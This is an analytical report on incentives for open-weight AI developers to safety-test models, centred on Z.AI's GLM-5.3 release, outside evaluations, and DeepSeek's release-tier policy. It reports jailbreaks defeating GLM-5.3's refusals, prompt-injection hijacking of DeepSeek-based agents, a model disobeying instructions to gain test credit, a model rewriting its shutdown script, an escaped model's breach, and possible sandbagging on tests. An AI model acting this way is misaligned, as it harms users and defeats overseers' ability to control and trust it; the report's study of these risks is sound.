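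Marginal-risk reasoning can also remove a developer's private reason to test. Suppose an existing open-weight model already makes possible 900 of the 1,000 of harm in the decision model, so publishing another dangerous model would add only 100. If a developer would make a profit of 100 by publishing and bears less than all of the added harm, it would publish regardless of the test result, so the test would be worth nothing to it. A court might still hold the developer liable if its model helped an attacker, even if the attacker could have used another one.

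Developers that host their models use similar reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that this last condition is meant to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition is very easy to meet when the other system is an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove. But a host can later restore safeguards it has relaxed, whereas a published model remains available for later developers to compare themselves with.

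### What a fair comparison requires

To know that its model adds little risk, a developer needs evidence about both its own model and the alternatives. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the marginal-risk framework. Evaluators specify the threat and assess the risk and defences that would exist without open models. They then present evidence of the added risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions and uncertainty. OpenAI followed a similar approach when it compared a retrained gpt-oss with three other companies' open-weight models.

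Marginal-risk reasoning, done properly, calls for more testing. But developers often leave out the comparison with existing alternatives, and Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't make it systematically. A developer that just asserts that similar models are already available saves the cost of testing, and outsiders may need months to show that the claim was wrong.

Whether a release seems to add dangerous capabilities can depend on which models it is compared with. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The release therefore looks like an advance compared with other open-weight models but adds nothing compared with hosted ones. Other open-weight models are the relevant comparison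 for an attacker whom a host would refuse or ban. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cautions against assuming that hosted models are safer, so evaluators should also check how well a host's defences work.

Marginal-risk reasoning does clearly benefit developers of weak models. A small company that publishes a translation model should not have to pay for a worst-case fine-tuning test in biology. Casper and colleagues point out that the number of open-weight models makes testing them all difficult, especially when the tests require retraining. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the best hosted models, standard tests for those that match them, and simpler tests for those well below them. Liu reports that DeepSeek's new policy also sorts models by comparing them with others.

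Even then, the developer needs some measure of the specific dangerous skill. A model's overall score could be misleading, since a model can be average overall but unusually good at hacking.

### Relying on a rival's tests

A developer that trails the leaders may decide that the leaders' tests make its own unnecessary. This is sometimes reasonable. If a leader removed its model's safeguards, retrained it as an attacker would and still found no dangerous capability, the result should also apply to a model that is weaker at the same tasks and would remain weaker after similar retraining. For example, the developer of a small model with much less biology knowledge than gpt-oss could reasonably cite OpenAI's study instead of repeating it.

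The inference fails when the leader hosts its model and judged it safe because of its filters and monitoring. An open-weight developer needs to know what the leader's model could do without those safeguards, and the leader may not have published that result.

It also fails when a model that trails overall is ahead in a dangerous skill. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can work out how to exploit real vulnerabilities. On Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking ability, it was still months behind the leading hosted models. Chinese labs are fine-tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks, according to Axios, so such uneven results are likely to recur.

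Price also matters. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model. The leader might have concluded from testing that its own model was too expensive for attacks on many small targets, but that conclusion would not apply to the cheaper model.

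Finding a dangerous capability in a leading model can warn developers who are further behind that their own models may soon have it. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, when it tested two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Given a gap of 4 to 7 months between hosted and open-weight models, open-weight developers might have expected to reach a similar level between August and November, although AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether they would. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases.

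This advance notice gives a trailing developer time to prepare its tests. It also gives the developer a reason to run them, if the developer would bear enough of the harm from a release that a bad result would change its decision.

If developers can rely on one another's tests, each also has a reason to wait for someone else to test first. The developer that does so bears the cost and the delay, while its rivals use the result for free. The rivals may also apply a favorable result to models it doesn't cover.

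### Competing on safety evidence

Developers could instead compete to produce the best evidence that their models are safe. For this to work, enough customers would have to prefer a well-tested model and be able to tell a thorough test from an easy one. The developer would also have to profit from that preference. People who download the weights for free pay nothing for better testing, so the money would have to come from hosted access, support contracts or another product.

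Large organisations are the customers most likely to want evidence of testing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that downloadable models currently do a poor job of serving customers who need a company that will answer for problems. An open-weight developer might win some of these customers by selling support and documenting its tests. But they would probably ask first about reliability and data leaks, which affect them directly. Testing whether someone could retrain the model to help make a pathogen would probably matter less to them, because it mostly protects other people.

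Researchers' concern for their professional reputation might encourage safety testing. Meinhardt and colleagues write that researchers at Chinese labs see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. If that community gave as much credit for careful safety studies as for high benchmark scores, those researchers would have a reason to ask their managers for the time and money to do such studies.

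Competition already encourages developers to measure one dangerous capability, hacking, because the same skill is useful for defence. Z.AI tested how GLM-5.3's hacking abilities compare with those of American models, and a high score helps it attract security companies as customers. A developer in that position has good reason to publish the result, but it may treat a high score as a selling point when it should be a reason to delay releasing the weights.

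## Testing by outsiders and damage to reputation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model without asking. Government institutes, security firms and competitors can download it, retrain it and publish what they find. They can also keep testing for years, with methods that didn't exist when the model came out.

Hosts have more control over what outsiders learn. A researcher can buy access to a hosted model, but has to work through its filters, and the host can close the account. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says that some providers give special access to researchers studying defence, but that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). Invited testers also face limits. METR, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss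 review.

An open-weight developer might skip a test because outsiders will run it for free, or it might test early to avoid first learning of a danger from someone else's report.

### Free tests and the threat of exposure

A popular model gets outside attention quickly. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and by 25 June two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.AI could learn from these evaluations without paying for them. The developer of an obscure model can't count on outside testing, so if it doesn't test the model itself, perhaps nobody will.

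Leaving tests to outsiders may save a developer little money, at least for hacking tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute spent an estimated $679 in usage fees to run Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, through 41 hacking tasks, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Staff time presumably cost much more, but a company that can train such a model can afford both. A developer that leaves tests to outsiders mostly avoids delay and the risk of a result it would have to act on.

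Outside tests also come too late to inform the decision to release the weights, unless the developer gives outsiders early access. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them, whatever the tests find. A developer that would have published anyway therefore loses nothing by waiting for outsiders, but outside tests are a poor substitute for internal ones at a developer that would hold back a dangerous model.

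The threat of exposure gives a developer that would otherwise publish a dangerous model a reason to test only if the expected cost of bad publicity exceeds its gain from publishing. In the decision model, the open-weight developer that bears 5% of the harm earns 100 by publishing a dangerous model and bears 50, so it gains 50. If outsiders always discover the danger and the publicity costs the developer 40, it still comes out 10 ahead, so it publishes and has no reason to test. If the publicity costs 60, publishing a dangerous model loses it 10, and a test that prevents this one time in ten is worth 1. If outsiders find the danger only half the time, the publicity has to cost more than 100 to give the developer a reason to test.

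A developer suffers this loss whether or not it tested, so the risk of exposure is a better incentive to test than a legal penalty for having known about the danger, which a developer can escape by not testing. In practice the loss may also depend on what the developer knew, because critics are likely to be harsher on a company that knew.

Publicity about a dangerous capability can also benefit a developer, since security companies buy hacking skills. A developer that bears 12% of the harm would lose 20 by publishing a dangerous model, so its test is worth 2. If an outside report of the model's strong hacking skills brought in 20 of new business, it would cancel the loss, and the test would be worth nothing to the developer.

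### In time for the next model

Outside results can still influence a developer's next release. CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release by CAISI's dating and 37 days before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. It found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and that its results on safeguards and security were mixed. Z.AI thus had a recent outside warning when it prepared GLM-5.3. It is unclear whether the warning changed anything, because the company attributed its later caution to what it had seen in its own model.

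An outside test of one version of a model may reveal little about the next, even when the two are closely related. Z.AI states in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training, which follows the main training run. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. People who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the base Z.AI used to build GLM-5.3. Few of them could match the company's post-training, but the increase shows how much a test can miss if it measures a model only as released.

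### Z.AI's launch of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Reports differ on who could use the model at first. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), subscribers to Z.AI's coding service had access that day, but Axios reported that only selected security partners did, in controlled environments. The likely explanation, from KrASIA, is that Z.AI limited only the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to partners and verified users. On 19 August, the company opened its API at the same price as GLM-5.2 and said it would release the weights on 28 August, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026).

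Z.AI explains the concern in its model card, writing that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. It calls this capability "emergent", which makes it sound more accidental than it was. Axios reported that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. The training apparently produced more of this skill than the company had planned.

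Z.AI published its own scores at launch. Besides the gain on ExploitBench, it reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2, and more than tripled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitGym.

Yicai's *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (2026) reports that Z.AI had also tried its models on real software, working since GLM-5.2 with more than ten security teams from Tsinghua University, Tencent and elsewhere. They had identified 2,436 distinct vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, and had begun reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases so that the software's makers could fix them.

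This work was useful and involved outsiders before the weights came out. But Z.AI chose those outsiders, and counting the bugs a model finds is as much a product demonstration as a safety test. On launch day the company introduced OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The number of bugs shows how capable the model is but not how easily a criminal could get its help.

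The safeguards matter more for that. The financial newspaper 证券时报, in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* (2026), describes three layers of safeguards. One screened requests before they reached the model, another checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and the third was the model's training to refuse. Z.AI said at launch that only the third layer would remain after the weights were released.

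### The weights and their licence

Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, the date it had announced. It said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to the technology site IT之家.

The licence lets people use, modify and sell the model freely, with one exception, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) describes. A company that sells access to AI models and whose group takes in more than $10 billion in twelve consecutive months must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model commercially. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

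This clause does very little against misuse. It applies only to a few giant cloud companies, which have their own security staff and reputations to protect, and not to smaller hosts or anyone running a private copy. It may be more useful commercially, since it gives Z.AI some say over the companies best placed to undercut its own hosted service. The licence of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.AI released a day earlier, does not include the clause.

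### What outsiders found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading American systems.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had restricted access to in the spring because of its hacking skills, did so in 56. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown browser vulnerability, and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack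 exploiting the vulnerability worked.

Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but added that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and its business depends on the idea that powerful models are safer behind a company's own controls. Its comparison also reflects the form of release as much as how careful either company was. Still, anyone who doubts Anthropic's results can get the same weights and repeat the tests, while a finding about a hosted model would be harder to check.

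Later tests broadly support both of Anthropic's claims. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a security research company, tested the model's official weights on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and refused none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar assessment. The lack of refusals is only moderate evidence of weak safeguards, since a model built for security work has to accept many offensive tasks.

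On 16 October, Epoch AI reported a gap of 6 to 7 months, which is longer than CAISI's four months, but the two used different sets of tests. Two weeks later, Epoch AI reported the low-cost Firefox attacks, which suggest that the skill carries over from benchmarks to real software.

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly got the opposite result. It tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, all based on known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, and scored the code the model submitted out of 16. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 at first, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute then checked its records and found that on 32 tasks the model had never called the scoring tool, so any working code it had written did not count. The institute changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and ran the tests again.

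| Who tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | Attempts | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | its own published figure | about 8.7 |
| CAISI | best of three per task | about 9.8 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | one per task | 0.61 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected run | one per task | 8.34 |

With the new settings, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, which the institute included for comparison, scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level of attack on eight tasks, GLM-5.2 on none and Opus 4.8 on one. The institute warned that the tests left out the browser's other protections and that the model might have seen published accounts of these vulnerabilities during training.

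A less careful tester might have published the 0.61 and reassured readers. Z.AI already knew how to run its own model and had reported a figure close to the corrected one, so outsiders were a poor substitute for the developer here. But they did show that Z.AI's figure was honest, which Z.AI couldn't have done itself.

Outside tests can also overstate a model's ability. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 open-source code with deliberately added flaws and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had an advantage because it recalled the original code from memory. When Irregular told it not to output memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway. A score that counted only correct answers would therefore have exaggerated the model's skill at finding flaws and would not have shown that it disobeyed instructions.

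All five organisations were studying hacking, which is probably the easiest severe danger for an outsider to measure. The benchmark is public, and a computer can check whether an exploit works. Biological tests need specialists and sometimes information that testers should not share, so a developer has less reason to fear that an outsider will expose a biological danger.

Outside testing also lagged behind releases. On 2 October, Japan's institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had already been available for download for five weeks.

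### What the two-week delay achieved

Defenders benefited somewhat, because Z.AI's partners could use the model on their own code while other people's access was limited, and the company had begun reporting vulnerabilities before the delay started. But two weeks is a short time to write fixes and get users to install them. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before its report on GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders with access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That work probably did more to prepare defenders for GLM-5.3 than Z.AI's delay.

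The delay seems to have done less for the safeguards. Z.AI knew that only trained refusals would survive the release, so it most needed to strengthen those. A month later, simple techniques defeated them in most of Anthropic's attempts. The refusals might have been weaker without the extra work, but no outside test of the earlier version exists for comparison. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks accomplished.

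It is also unclear whether a bad result could have stopped the release. When Z.AI announced the delay, it had not finished the tests, but it promised the weights within about two weeks and then published them on schedule. Its early findings did lead it to delay the weights and change how it first provided access. The later evaluation may have changed what the model refuses to do, but nothing public suggests that it put the decision to publish in doubt.

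The damage from publishing may also be smaller than the test results suggest. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and even the most compressed version that KIberblick lists takes up 217 gigabytes. KIberblick argues that an attacker with the hardware to run it could already have paid for a hosted model. That is a fair point about cost, but a host might refuse or ban some attackers, and they could rent hardware to run GLM-5.3 themselves.

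The delay did set a precedent. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a governance researcher at Concordia AI said it was the first time, to the best of their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not a disinterested source, but the claim is plausible. The public delay makes it a little harder for the next Chinese developer to claim that no lab delays weights for safety reasons.

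Z.AI has said little in reply to its critics. AsiaOne reports that the company did not immediately respond when a reporter asked about Irregular's findings. 证券时报's article on Anthropic's findings contains no new reply from Z.AI, and cites the company's launch-day account of its three layers in response to the criticism. The two companies' statements are compatible, because Z.AI built several safeguards for its hosted service and Anthropic criticised what was left once people could download the model.

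The case fits the idea that expecting outside tests encourages a developer to test first. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.2 within about three weeks, so Z.AI could expect the same for GLM-5.3, and by announcing the danger itself it avoided looking careless or surprised. The case fits a commercial motive just as well, because Z.AI was about to sell a vulnerability scanner, and saying that its model was too good at hacking to release immediately was good advertising for that product.

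### Who makes a developer pay

**Customers** could punish a developer most directly, but the little evidence there is suggests that they don't. On 16 September, a month after the launch, Z.AI said that 100 security companies had built its GLM models into their products and operations, and that cybersecurity was the first specialised market to bring it large-scale revenue. This shows that Z.AI's own warning didn't put customers off, and many of them probably wanted the hacking skill that prompted it. Z.AI's statement came before CAISI's and Anthropic's reports, so it doesn't show how customers reacted to those.

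Weak safeguards can even attract buyers. Hall reports that after an escaped OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is the clearest example of an unfavorable outside report on a popular open-weight developer. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted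 to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

According to the same report, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That growth came before the report, so it can't show how users responded to its findings. It does show that DeepSeek's models could spread very quickly despite serious flaws, many of which a buyer could have found with a few days of testing. Chinese open-weight models were still popular in August 2026, when they made up seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites.

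A better test would compare weekly downloads of GLM-5.3 with those of a similar model that received no bad report, before and after 17 and 29 September. Without such a comparison, growth in the whole market could easily hide one developer's loss of customers.

Customers have more reason to act on the hijacking result than on a finding that GLM-5.3 helps attackers, because hijacking could expose their own passwords. If concern for reputation affects open-weight developers' testing at all, it is likely to make them test for hijacking before they test for biological weapons capabilities.

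**Cloud hosts** could refuse to offer a model after a bad report. This would hurt a developer that wants its model used everywhere, but would cost it little direct revenue, since hosts often pay the developer nothing. A refusal could even send customers to the developer's own service. Private copies would remain in use whatever the hosts decided. Others can also spread a model before outside reports appear, as the company Unsloth did with GLM-5.3 when it offered compressed versions on the day Z.AI published the weights.

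**Investors** can trade Z.AI's shares in Hong Kong, so the share price is a rough measure of their reaction. The shares fell 3.6% on 14 August, when the company announced GLM-5.3 and the delay. KrASIA contrasts this with the enthusiasm for GLM-5.2, which had helped push the shares up more than 2,000% between the January listing and late June. The fall is small beside that rise, and investors may have been reacting to GLM-5.3's benchmark scores or price, or to other news that day. If they did dislike the delay, they were punishing the company for being cautious rather than for releasing a dangerous model.

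**Governments** have stronger tools, including the US review of some models before release, but CAISI's reports alone are mostly a form of publicity. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A government buyer in Washington may take such a report very seriously, but a customer in China or Brazil may see it as an attack on a competitor, even if the measurements are sound.

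Some people in policy circles doubt that blaming the developer helps. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their networks. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities. As more people accept this view, any single company suffers less for publishing a dangerous model.

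**Researchers and rivals** reacted fastest. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). Criticism from competitors may not trouble a Chinese developer much, and may make its model look more impressive. Praise from safety researchers in China could matter more to its staff, and Z.AI earned some by delaying.

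### Safety advocates disagree about open releases

Open-weight developers would have more to fear if everyone who worries about AI risk condemned dangerous releases, but they don't.

Some people oppose open-weight releases because the harm is severe and nobody can undo it. They also want to establish a norm against these releases before models become much more dangerous, and to warn people early so that they have more credibility if something goes wrong.

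Others worry mainly that future AI systems could escape human control. Some of them expect many people to die because open-weight models help amateurs make biological weapons, but still think it would be a mistake to campaign against publishing such models now. They argue that the benefits for safety research and public awareness could outweigh the deaths. They also think a fight with the many supporters of open models would use up political support that safety advocates will need later. They would change their view for models that could greatly speed up AI research, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help.

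This argument depends heavily on how much researchers use the largest open models. Sceptics reply that most safety work uses small models, so developers could publish those, keep the strongest private, and preserve most of the research benefit. They also point out that a model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, and the developer could then publish it without knowing that it was far more dangerous than the tests suggested.

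People on both sides nevertheless want developers to test. Even some who would not campaign against the release of a dangerous model say it would be unacceptable for a company to release one without properly evaluating it. Critics could agree to condemn a developer for failing to test, or for hiding what it found, while still disagreeing about whether it should have published the weights. Such criticism would give a developer a reason to test even if no result would stop it from releasing the model, but not a reason to act on the results.

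## Voluntary commitments by open-weight developers

Before it has any test results, a developer can promise to test its models and keep the weights of any dangerous one private. Critics can then check its conduct against that specific promise. Meta made such a promise in 2025, Z.AI helped write a set of recommendations in November 2026, and DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026.

### DeepSeek's policy

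DeepSeek's earlier safety policies were hard to find, and the AI Agent Index lists them as "Unknown" in its entry on *DeepSeek-V3*, a model from December 2024. The new document is a 12-page public summary of an internal framework. The fullest account of it is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking and the autonomous improvement of AI systems.

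In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. On the second question, Liu explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

The answer to the third question depends on the form of release, so DeepSeek assesses hosting and open weights separately, and permission to host a model does not cover publishing its weights. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. 程 lists this test only as a condition for the middle of the policy's three tiers, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), Liu and 赵 all report that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to release openly.

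For each risk area, DeepSeek sets the tier by comparing the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading hosted ones, ignoring the model's overall ranking.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that survive release), a test without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
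| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome that the developer considers unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it. For each harm, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the risk the model adds, and the model's contribution to cumulative risk. DeepSeek says it will not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It may instead pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, 凤凰网科技 reports.

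The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee can also invite outside experts.

### One model in three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores it out of 100 in each area. These scores are invented, and a real comparison would use many tests.

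| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 62 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 48 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 55 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

The model trails in three areas, but its hacking score puts it in L2 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek can offer the model through the API once it judges the filtered version safe enough. It can publish the weights only if it meets all the L2 conditions and the committee agrees.

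If further training raised the hacking score to 86, the model would move to L3. DeepSeek could then publish the weights only if its analysis found a margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

Now suppose DeepSeek leaves the model at 70 and waits a month, during which a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75. DeepSeek's model is as dangerous as before, but it is now in L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. The rule is therefore strictest for whoever leads the open-weight field. Risk can accumulate this way when developers compare themselves with one another, although DeepSeek could catch some of it with its separate estimate of cumulative risk.

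A real DeepSeek model would probably fall into L1. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that the August version of V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than both the best open-weight and the best hosted models in every area tested. DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the findings, and the two organisations agreed the fee beforehand.

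The same assessment found serious weaknesses. When Concordia AI adapted its attacks to the model's defences, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise such tests, so these percentages may not reflect its behaviour in real use. Even so, a model can be in L1 in every area and still be easy to misuse, and the "applicable safety assessment" would be the only remaining check before its release.

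### What stays inside the company

DeepSeek promises a model card, a public description of the model, with every release. The card must include technical details and known limitations, state that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, and name the risk areas covered. It must also summarise the results, including those of outside evaluations, and give the reasons for releasing the model. DeepSeek promises a longer technical report only where appropriate.

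程's list of the required contents does not include the model's tier or the committee's decision. DeepSeek also only has to record the L3 safety margin internally. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses. ChinaTechNews is not the most careful source, since it wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing instead of Hangzhou, but these claims are consistent with the other accounts. 程 also asks how DeepSeek will quantify the margin.

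DeepSeek therefore decides which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and how much margin is enough. For an L2 model, it only has to consider a staged release. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases, which should help. But the committee that approves the release consists of DeepSeek staff, some of whom work on the product.

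The test without filters is also milder than a worst-case fine-tuning test, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. None of the published accounts of the policy mentions retraining the model to remove them. Concordia AI did not retrain V4 Pro, because it tested the model only through the API.

One of the promised safeguards looks weak. DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy, but according to ChinaTechNews it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use them. DeepSeek would have to add separate terms, and criminals would ignore those.

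### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The November framework by Tse and colleagues includes more than DeepSeek promises. Besides lower thresholds for open weights, worst-case fine-tuning tests and the three risk zones, it recommends audits with full access to the weights and the model's internal states. It also recommends new tests after certain changes, including new post-training methods, new tool-use abilities and a different form of release. Under that rule, Z.AI could not have relied on its tests of GLM-5.2 when it released GLM-5.3, which has the same base model but different post-training.

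The thresholds are less definite. Tse and colleagues recommend judging holistically, weighing where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. A developer could defend almost any borderline release by being optimistic about society's resilience.

DeepSeek tests for loss of control before every open release, but Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there. Their framework does adopt red lines for loss of control from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

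The framework is a weak commitment. Three Z.AI employees contributed to it, but it makes recommendations without committing Z.AI to follow them. If the company released its next model without a worst-case fine-tuning test, it would be ignoring its own advice but not breaking a promise. That would be embarrassing, which gives Z.AI some reason to run the test, but an explicit promise would give it a stronger one.

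### Meta's framework of 2025

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, was an earlier attempt by a large open-weight developer to tie release to risk. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta promised not to release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta also promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce that risk.

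Meta categorized models by the harm they could enable, while DeepSeek categorizes them by how they compare with other models. But Meta's strictest category was also partly relative, because the word "uniquely" in its definition excluded models that add nothing to what attackers can already do.

Two months later, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against the framework. In 2026 it kept Muse Spark on its own servers. That decision is weak evidence that the framework influenced Meta, since the company also had a commercial reason to keep control of a model it could sell access to. Meta has since published an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Tse and colleagues cite as acknowledging that methods for monitoring open weights after release are still underdeveloped.

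Meta never promised to publish its assessments, so DeepSeek's promise of a statement in every model card is an improvement.

### Real tests or weak ones

A promise to withhold dangerous weights gives some developers a reason to test badly. In the decision model, a developer that bears 5% of the harm gains 50 by publishing a dangerous model. If it has promised to test and to withhold such a model, an accurate test makes it lose that 50 one time in ten, or 5 on average. It could avoid this loss by skipping the test, but it would then have to lie in the model card or leave out the statement that it evaluated the model. A weak test that never finds anything avoids the same loss and lets the developer make that statement truthfully.

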